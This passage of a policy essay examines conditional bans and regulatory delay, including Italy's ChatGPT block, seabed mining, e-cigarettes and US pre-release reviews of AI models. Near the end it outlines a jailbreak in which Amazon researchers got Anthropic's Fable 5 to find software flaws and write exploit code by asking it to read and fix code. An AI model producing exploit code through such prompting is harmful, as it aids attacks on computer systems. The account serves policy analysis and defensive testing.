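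A slow licence in one country can also harm producers in another. In 2011 the Swiss company Syngenta began selling American farmers Viptera, a genetically modified maize that US regulators had approved and Chinese regulators had not. Grain handlers mix maize from many farms, so Viptera turned up in cargoes for China, which began rejecting them in late 2013 and did not approve the maize until December 2014. American farmers bore much of the cost of the delay. Farmers who had never planted Viptera sued Syngenta over the fall in prices, and the company agreed in 2017 to pay about $1.5 billion.

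Online services are easier to withdraw from a single country. When an Italian regulator objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI switched it off in Italy and kept it running elsewhere.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). Ten days earlier, the Garante had received a report of a breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,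 said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. OpenAI itself withdrew the service.

On April 12, Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the authority's restrictions, with a deadline of April 30. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it handled their data, and make new users declare that they were adults. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. It also had to let people correct or delete false statements about them and object to the use of their data.

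The slowest task, an age verification system, was not due until September 30, so it did not delay the reopening. ChatGPT returned on April 28 after four weeks, with what the Garante called "enhanced transparency and rights for European users", according to DW. The changes also reached people outside Italy, possibly because the law Italy had enforced applies across the European Union.

The order bound OpenAI rather than its users, who could still reach ChatGPT by hiding their location. They could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate how many people in Italy would have sought out these tools without the block. On the first working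 day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52.2 points above that estimate on Google's 0-to-100 index, and over the week they averaged 20.6 points above it. Use of Tor bridges, the unlisted entry points that firewalls find hardest to detect, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined how the block affected software developers' work, using dated public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, before and after the block. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They suggested that developers had lost time looking for a way round the block.

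That result was fragile, because only about 2 percent of users published a finished version on a given day and broader measures of output showed no clear fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper. It used a larger sample and broader measures and found no overall effect on output, though Italian users resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's programming answers were often wrong and beginners were slow to notice. The VPN and Tor figures did not change from the first paper.

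Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed developers for longer and found a loss.

| Study | Developers | Period compared | Effect of the block on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 8,193 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and after | Finished versions down about 50% among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | More than 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change; less experienced users produced more |
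| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Down 6.4% |

The studies disagree about the harm to productivity but agree that people tried to evade the block. Bonabi and colleagues also found that VPN searches fell back to their old level once the block ended, which suggests that people had been looking for a way to reach ChatGPT. None of the studies could measure how many got through. Many companies forbid VPNs on their machines, and many developers had no need to evade the block because they could legally switch to rival tools such as GitHub Copilot.

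These figures cover a few weeks in 2023, when ChatGPT was much weaker than the systems available now. It could answer questions and write short pieces of code, but it couldn't carry out long projects by itself. Losing a current system would probably disrupt developers' work more and give them a stronger reason to evade a block, but the Italian data aren't enough to estimate how much stronger.

### Seabed mining

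Potato-sized lumps of rock on the Pacific floor contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The richest known area, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, lies outside any country's waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, anyone who wants to mine there needs a member state as sponsor and a contract from the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has issued none for commercial mining because its members have not finished the rules, called the mining code.

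A 1994 agreement on the convention contains a clause meant to prevent endless delay. A member state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can give the Authority two years to finish the rules. If the Authority misses the deadline, its council must still "consider and provisionally approve" any pending application. In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used the clause on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

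The International Seabed Authority missed its July 9, 2023 deadline for adopting a mining code. After that date, its council had to "consider" applications even without a code, but governments disagreed about whether it could refuse them. The council held that commercial mining should not begin before the rules existed. Nobody had filed an application, so the requirement was not applied. The council then aimed to finish the code in 2025 and missed that date too.

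The ultimatum may have hurt Nauru's case. Palau and other Pacific states launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022. By July 2026, more than 40 governments had taken positions against mining in international waters, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against it.

The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025. Instead, in April 2025, a few days after President Trump ordered faster permits, its American subsidiary applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to mine in the Pacific. The United States never ratified the convention, and a 1980 law lets NOAA license American companies to mine the deep seabed. Leticia Carvalho, who heads the Authority, said that any such unilateral action would violate international law. In an opinion piece, *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*,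 James (2026) describes the American licences as a way to bypass UN protections.

The company remains in the old system, and two of its subsidiaries are suing the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court, in the chamber's first contentious case. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first judicial examination of the limits of the Authority's discretion.

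As of December 2026, both routes are still open, but neither has led to a mine. In July, the Authority's council again delayed the mining rules and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported that the Authority's annual session then ended without agreement on a code.

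NOAA has certified The Metals Company's application for exploration, a step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued on September 30, arguing that the agency had kept studies of the environmental effects from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects NOAA to decide on an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

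Others are following it. In June NOAA found a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, in "substantial compliance" with its application requirements (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). In November the US government awarded its first seabed exploration leases, for 31.5 million acres, after a private company bid $6 million (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Those leases cover US federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

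Unlike Uber, which had to move its cars to find another regulator, The Metals Company could seek another licence to mine in the same zone. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is meant to prevent this by barring its members from recognising claims to minerals mined outside its system. That could make it risky for a smelter or shipping company in a member state to handle the metal, so an American permit may be worth less than it appears.

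### Unapproved e-cigarettes in the United States

E-cigarettes are an example of a large market in which a licensing requirement is easy to evade. In August 2016 the FDA brought them under a law that requires its permission before a company sells any tobacco product introduced since February 2007. That made nearly every e-cigarette on sale unlicensed. The agency let existing products stay on sale while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the application deadline to 2022. Health groups sued, and a federal judge moved the deadline up to 2020. Companies then filed applications for more than six million products, and the FDA did not authorise its first e-cigarette until October 2021.

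In January 2020 the FDA announced a crackdown on the flavoured cartridges popular with teenagers, but not on disposable devices. Chinese manufacturers supplied flavoured disposables instead. According to sales data obtained by the Associated Press, shops sold 365 kinds of disposable e-cigarette in early 2020 and more than 5,800 by mid-2023, most of them in flavours the FDA had never authorised. By July 2025 the agency had authorised 39 e-cigarette products in total. The tobacco company Altria estimates that illicit disposables make up more than 60 percent of the American market, though it sells authorised products and would benefit from a crackdown.

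Enforcement against unauthorised e-cigarettes has not kept up with sales. In September 2025 officials announced their largest seizure, 4.7 million devices with a retail value of $86.5 million, many of them in mislabelled shipments. Annual sales are in the billions of dollars. The devices are small, thousands of shops sell them, and importers can change brand names faster than the FDA can issue warning letters.

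Teenage vaping fell despite the illegal market. About 5.4 million American pupils reported recently using e-cigarettes in 2019, compared with 1.6 million in 2024. The licensing system's clearest failure was that a firm that applied and waited could lose customers to one that sold its product without a licence. The FDA also knew least about the devices that people were buying.

### Who bears the risk

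When an activity moves abroad and brings a local risk with it, the people who live there may accept that risk for good reasons, as Rwanda did when it wanted blood delivered by drone. But patients recruited for a treatment that isn't allowed in their doctor's home country may not know that this is why the doctor came.

Sediment from a mining machine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone will spread the same way under an American permit as under an international one. More than 40 years after a 1979 mining test there, scientists could still see the machine's tracks, although some small animals had come back. The countries that wanted to wait would share the damage but have no inspector on the ship.

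When users turn to illegal suppliers, the risk stays in the country but regulators lose information about it. In 2019 and early 2020, a lung disease linked to vaping put about 2,800 Americans in hospital, and 68 people died. Investigators traced most cases to vitamin E acetate, an oil that illegal sellers used to thicken cannabis liquids. Cannabis was illegal under federal law, so no national regulator was checking the ingredients. These products were sold under an outright prohibition, and some users would have bought them anyway, but a conditional ban can create the same kind of market if it lasts long enough.

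### Counting the moves

No register records why a company went abroad. Firms that lobby against a rule have a reason to blame it for their departure, and some would have left anyway. A project abroad or in another state may also predate the rule that seems to explain it. Californian utilities own more than a quarter of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, but planning for it began before California's 1976 ban on new plants. Companies that start abroad are never counted as departures, and neither are researchers who switch to another subject.

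Evasion is hard to count, so researchers rely on traces such as searches for VPNs. These can overstate evasion, since some people who search for a VPN never use one. Shop sales data can understate it by missing online sellers. Italy's block on ChatGPT was unusually easy to study because it began suddenly, ended a month later, and applied to only one country, so its neighbours could serve as a comparison. Most conditional bans begin before an industry exists and last for years, so there is no earlier level of use to compare with.

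### When moving still slows a technology

A developer loses little time by moving if the destination has everything it needs. Companies could develop driverless trucks in Texas while California still banned them, because Texas has long highways and plenty of freight.

Embryo editing is harder to move abroad. A company needs skilled embryologists, willing patients, years of follow-up and investors who will accept the risk of prosecution or scandal, and few places with loose rules have all of these. Mitochondrial replacement spread to clinics abroad, but mainly as an unproven fertility treatment, and that use provided little evidence about whether it prevents disease.

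The Metals Company's move to the American route has also been slow. More than five years after Nauru gave its notice, the company still has no permission to mine commercially, and the American route has taken about 20 months so far. The company may well get an American permit before the Authority finishes its code, but it will then need customers and shipping partners, many of them in countries that have promised not to recognise its claim.

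## How can a conditional ban be written so that it ends?

Legislators who write a conditional ban can specify what happens if the regulator is late. Many don't, and the ban continues, as it did for commercial drones. Others have set deadlines that courts can enforce, attached automatic consequences to missed deadlines, let some activity start early, or given the ban an expiry date. These designs differ mainly in who is worse off when a decision is late.

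### Suing a late agency

American agencies must finish their work "within a reasonable time" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and courts can order them to take action that they have unreasonably delayed. But a plaintiff has to identify a specific step that the agency must take, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). Anglers who sued to protect river herring, for example, lost because the statute provided only that officials "may" write a plan. A photographer who had sued the FAA before 2012 would probably have lost too, because Congress had not yet ordered a rule for small drones.

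Judges then decide whether the delay is unreasonable. Most use six factors from a 1984 decision, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC). The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason", and any timetable from Congress helps to define what is reasonable. Delay is less tolerable when health is at stake than when only money is. Judges also consider how much the delay harms the people waiting, and whether hurrying this task would hold up more important ones. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the agency acted in bad faith. TRAC concerned telephone charges. The court thought the delays were serious, but it let the Federal Communications Commission propose its own dates and had it report on its progress every 60 days.

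An agency's other work is often its best defence against a claim of delay. Even decades of delay can be reasonable if the agency lacks the resources to act, according to a legal text also titled *Agency Delay*. When an agency misses a deadline set by Congress, some courts order it to act, while others still weigh the six factors and count the missed deadline against it. Deadlines achieve little if nobody enforces them. Sylvester mentions a programme to keep terrorists from buying ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser they can turn into explosives. Congress ordered it in 2008, and it was still unfinished in 2024.

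Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the factors malleable and increasingly ineffective, and want judges to examine an agency's operations and its congressional deadlines in a more structured way. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in an immigration case in February 2026, asks the Supreme Court whether judges should drop the factors and apply the act's own words. It also asks whether a case over agency delay ends if the government finally acts during the appeal. If it does, an agency can avoid an unfavourable precedent by acting before the court rules.

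A plaintiff who wins a case over agency delay usually gets only a deadline for a decision. In 2009 the EPA agreed to a request to reconsider its limits on lead dust in homes, but eight years later it had not proposed a rule. According to Judge Schroeder's opinion in *A Community Voice v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), the agency argued that it had to begin a rulemaking but had no duty to finish one. The court gave it 90 days to propose a rule and another year to complete it. The EPA issued new limits in 2019, the same court found them inadequate in 2021, and the EPA issued stricter ones in 2024. In *NRDC v. USEPA* (2020), campaigners had waited more than a decade for an answer about a pesticide in pet collars. The court ordered the agency to give one, and the agency refused their request, but they could then appeal the refusal.

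Court-ordered deadlines can slip as well. A 1976 law required the EPA to write rules for handling hazardous waste by April 1978. According to *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judge ordered the agency to finish by December 1979, then moved the date to autumn 1980 and later extended it again. The EPA issued the landfill rules in July 1982.

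### Hammers

Congress responded with the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*. They set 76 deadlines for the EPA, and GAO counted eight that came with a hammer, a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. The most drastic hammers would ban burying hazardous wastes or pumping them underground. The bans would take effect for different groups of wastes on dates between November 1986 and May 1990, unless the EPA had set treatment standards for a group or found that its disposal was safe.

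By 1988 the EPA had completed fewer than half of the 76 tasks, according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste*. It did issue all five land-disposal rules on time, but it met some of those dates only by postponing the harder wastes. For two of the five groups, Congress had provided a "soft hammer", which let firms keep using better-built landfills if they certified that they had no practical way to treat the waste. The EPA left some of these wastes until the last rule, in May 1990, when a complete ban would have applied to anything still without a standard.

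The hammers also affected what the rules required. The EPA had first considered exempting waste that posed little risk, which would have meant modelling how each chemical would move through groundwater. Instead, it chose the best treatment already in use for each waste and required everyone to match the results (*EPA Cancels Invitations to Its Own Program*, 1994). Such rules were much quicker to write but could force firms to treat waste that was not very dangerous. EPA (1990) estimated that the last rule, which covered 349 listed wastes, would cost industry $350 million to $440 million a year. Because there were too few treatment plants, the agency could give firms up to two more years to comply.

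Many of the standards relied on incineration, and in 1993 the EPA announced an 18-month freeze on new capacity for burning hazardous waste. A year earlier, an appeals court had struck down part of the last rule because it let firms make some wastes less flammable or corrosive without treating the toxic chemicals in them. By 1991, the EPA's waste programme was concentrating almost entirely on the 1984 requirements, according to Hill (1991), a lawyer at the agency. In a case study of hammers, the Congressional Research Service also reports that the agency neglected other duties and had too little time to resolve some scientific questions.

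The land-disposal hammer was a threat to the EPA mainly because it would have hurt so many firms. Starting on a known date, refineries and chemical plants across the country would have had nowhere to put their waste, and the agency would have taken the blame. A ban on a new technology creates no such deadline, because the activity is already illegal and simply stays illegal while the agency delays. To put the same pressure on the FAA, Congress would have had to make small drones legal on a set date, under simple limits of its own, unless the agency had issued a rule by then.

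Congress can also use the agency's draft as the default. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the FDA's proposed food labels would become binding if it did not finish the final rules within 24 months. The final rules came out in January 1993, about two months late. This default is less crude than a total ban or total freedom, but it works only if the agency has published a proposal. The default also has to be clear. The seabed-mining clause that Nauru invoked left governments arguing over whether the Authority had to approve applications.

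*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton 2026) argues that hammers also discourage lawsuits. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote strict mortgage standards that would take effect automatically unless a new consumer agency issued rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied data, won adjusted fee limits for small loans, and did not sue. For debit-card fees, Congress asked the Federal Reserve for a "reasonable and proportional" limit but set no default, so a bank that got the rule struck down would face no limit. Lipton suspects this is why the Federal Reserve raised its cap from a proposed 12 cents per payment to 21 cents. Merchants sued, arguing that the cap was too high. A judge struck it down in 2025, and the decision is now on appeal.

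This comparison covers only two rules, and lenders had other reasons to cooperate just after a crisis. But the logic applies in reverse to conditional bans, where opponents of a technology, such as the Teamsters in their suit over California's driverless trucks, have little to lose by challenging the rule that ended the ban. Lipton, who wants Congress to use hammers in AI legislation too, concedes that legislators find it harder to agree on a strict default than to leave the details to an agency.

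### When the regulator says nothing

Under American drug law, a company may start a clinical trial if the FDA does not respond within 30 days, but it may not sell a drug until the FDA approves it. This difference is reasonable because an early trial exposes a few dozen volunteers under close medical supervision, while a drug on sale may reach millions of people. However, if reviewers miss a danger within the 30 days, the volunteers bear the risk.

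The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 kept the ban on selling unapproved drugs but gave the FDA more money to review them. Companies pay a fee with most new applications, now more than $4 million, and the fees paid for hundreds of extra staff. The agency aims to decide nearly all of these applications by a target date. For a new kind of drug, the target is usually ten months after the agency accepts the application, or six if the drug promises a major improvement. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

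If the FDA misses a target, there is no legal effect and the drug stays off the market. But the fee programme expires every five years, so the FDA regularly has to show Congress and the companies what it has achieved. Reviewers can also meet the target by turning an application down and explaining what is missing.

Critics say that target dates lead to hurried approvals. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. Congressional auditors had earlier found that companies withdrew for safety reasons 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after it. Both findings can be true, because rushing could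 affect a few drugs without changing the overall rate much.

Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on drug review, and critics fear that this makes the agency reluctant to disappoint the companies that pay them. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. As at the EPA, work with deadlines got most of the resources.

User fees can't shorten a ban that lasts until a rule exists, because the agency has no applicants to charge.

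### Limited permission during the ban

A drug trial legally runs under an exemption from the ban on unapproved drugs. The company uses the exemption to collect the data the FDA needs to lift the ban for that drug. California's permits for driverless trucks work similarly, because the miles a company drives at one stage qualify it to apply for the next.

Other exemptions produce less useful evidence. When the Transportation Department exempted Nuro's delivery robot in 2020, it required the company to report on how the robots performed and to consult the communities where they operated. Nuro put few of them on the road, so regulators learned little. The FAA exempted thousands of drone operators but hardly checked on them.

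The European Union's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state was supposed to have at least one by August 2026. The deadline is now August 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Exemptions may also weaken the pressure for a general rule, because a company that has one gains an advantage over competitors without one. A cap like the one on Zoox's robotaxis reduces this problem. Ideally the cap would allow enough activity to answer the regulator's questions but not enough to run a full business, so that the exempted company still wants the rule.

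### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a ban on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 1997 California banned human cloning for five years, and the same law set up a committee to study it. The committee reported in January 2002, which gave legislators evidence in time, and they made the ban on reproductive cloning permanent before it expired.

California banned facial recognition in police body cameras from January 2020 to January 2023. A bill to extend the ban failed in 2022, so it lapsed even though the state had adopted no rules for the technology. When a ban has a fixed end date, the technology's supporters can wait for it to expire, so they have little reason to help write the rules that would replace it.

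In December 2020, New York barred schools from using facial recognition until July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner allowed it, whichever was later. The ban could not end without the commissioner's decision, and because that decision had no deadline, the ban could have lasted indefinitely. If the law had used "earlier" instead, schools could have started using facial recognition a year before the state's study of the technology came out in August 2023. The next month, the commissioner prohibited facial recognition in schools but let districts decide about other biometric tools.

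Renewal can also become a habit, as it has with the American clause on edited embryos.

### Europe's delay of its AI rules

In Europe, late preparation has delayed the safeguards while the technology has stayed on sale. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including rules on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These systems include software that screens job applicants or helps the police. The simplest way to comply is to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU recognises as meeting the law.

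The European Commission requested these standards from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many national governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to tie the rules' start date to the availability of standards. For stand-alone systems, the duties would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they would apply twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest. SMEunited, which represents small firms, supported this link, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed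 dates.

The European Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect in late July 2026, less than a week before the first duties were due.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

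By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management. If the others are late again, companies will have to comply without them, or legislators will have to pass another delay. Fixed dates at least stop the Commission from postponing the duties by not confirming that the standards are ready.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by digital-rights groups, objects that the delay leaves people without the full safeguards for longer in areas such as policing and education. The groups also point out that the new dates encourage companies to launch early, because systems already on sale are exempt until their makers change them significantly. A company that sells one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model afterwards as long as its design stays the same. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) also criticises the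 delay, but argues that the requirements are excessive and the EU has only bought itself time.

The Commission estimated that changing the dates would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have compared this saving with the harm that high-risk systems could do in the meantime.

The delay also changes who wants the regulator to hurry. A company that can't sell its product until a standard exists will push for the standard, while a European company that is already selling has less reason to. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards.

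### Who bears the cost of a late regulator

| Design | If the regulator is late | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban until a rule exists, with no deadline | The ban continues | Developers and the people who would have benefited |
| Deadline that courts can enforce | The ban continues until someone sues and wins a new date | The same people, plus the cost of the lawsuit |
| Hammer that imposes a ban | An existing activity becomes illegal | Firms that rely on it, and their customers |
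| Hammer that makes the agency's proposal binding | The unfinished proposal becomes law | Whoever the draft treats badly |
| Permission on silence | The activity starts without a full check | The people exposed to it, such as trial volunteers |
| User fees with target dates | The product stays off the market | The applicant, and patients who need the drug |
| Capped exemptions | Activity continues up to the cap | Firms without an exemption, and customers beyond the cap |
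| Sunset clause | The ban lapses | The public, if no protection has replaced it |
| Duties that wait for the regulator | Sales continue without the duties | The people whom the technology affects |

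## What happened when AI models were held back before the rules existed?

Since August 15, 2023, companies in China have had to register with the government before offering the public a chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the rule that July as part of interim measures on generative AI. It covers services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. The company assesses its own model's security and files the details. The process is officially a registration, but regulators also test the model, and the service can't open until they accept the filing. The measures exempt research and models that a company uses only internally, so laboratories could keep developing models while they waited.

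Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but offered it only to invited users. Regulators cleared it and several competitors on August 31, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

Applicants can learn much of what they have to show from a technical standard that a government committee published in February 2024. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to decline, and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. Passing can still involve guesswork. In 2024 an employee of one AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed at first without a clear explanation, and that the process took months.

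The standard's first risk category is content that violates "core socialist values", and no category covers a model's ability to hack computers. The Chinese review is therefore better at controlling chatbots' output than at preventing the harms that worried American officials in 2026. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the review as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may output.

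Foreign products have fared much worse. In early 2025 Apple arranged to use models from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, for AI features on iPhones in China, but regulators had still not cleared them by the middle of that year. Samsung avoided the problem by using Baidu's model in the phones it sells there. Registration is only one obstacle. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers from its models.

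### The American order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The Trump administration had opposed regulating AI, but it began drafting a process for examining such models before release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, allowed up to 30.

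Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners before the public gets it. The order also creates no rights that a court can enforce, so a company couldn't use it to sue over a longer review.

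The agencies had until August 1 to set up the tests and the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered model. It also warns that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biological weapons, could fall outside the review.

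### Anthropic switches off two models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable passes requests on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Before the launch, Anthropic spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, with help from the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

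On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

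The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Applying this standard to the whole industry would halt nearly every new model, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

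Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the older models could check it.

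The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed both were very strong. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable came back on July 1, after 19 days.

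If Anthropic's tests are right, the hold did little for safety. Attackers could already get the same help from other models, so the share of expected harm that the wait removed (r in the delay condition) was close to zero for this jailbreak. Anthropic could probably also have trained the classifier while Fable stayed online. The best defence of the hold is that officials may not have known this on June 12, and a few days of caution are worthwhile if the possible loss is very large. But comparing Fable with older models should take less time than the 18 days the controls lasted.

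The hold led to some broader changes. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded access to new models and their safeguards before release, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Without an agreed scale, the Commerce Department had no standard for when to impose or lift controls. The draft may be the most useful result of the episode, though the companies could have written it without an emergency order.

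The suspension also hurt Anthropic's customers, because companies that had built Fable into their own software suddenly lost it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might call the models, and to check whether foreign staff could reach them indirectly.

### OpenAI's limited launch

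OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company expected to have to stagger the release, but not to start with around 20 partners that the government approved individually. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported.

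Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices made the request because they wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Altman, although OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. The executive order had given all three only a consulting role in designing the review, and the agencies in charge had not finished designing it.

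DW links the request to fears that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to find flaws in software. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of approval "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Compliance was formally voluntary, but the government had forced a competitor's product offline two weeks earlier.

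OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, after a 13-day delay. With Fable, officials were concerned about a specific jailbreak that Anthropic could work on fixing. With GPT-5.6, they wanted time for general testing and have published little of what they found, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the model safer.

### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that joins may share its models with other governments. Britain's AI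 Security Institute, which tested Fable before its launch, could lose access if the framework forbids sharing.

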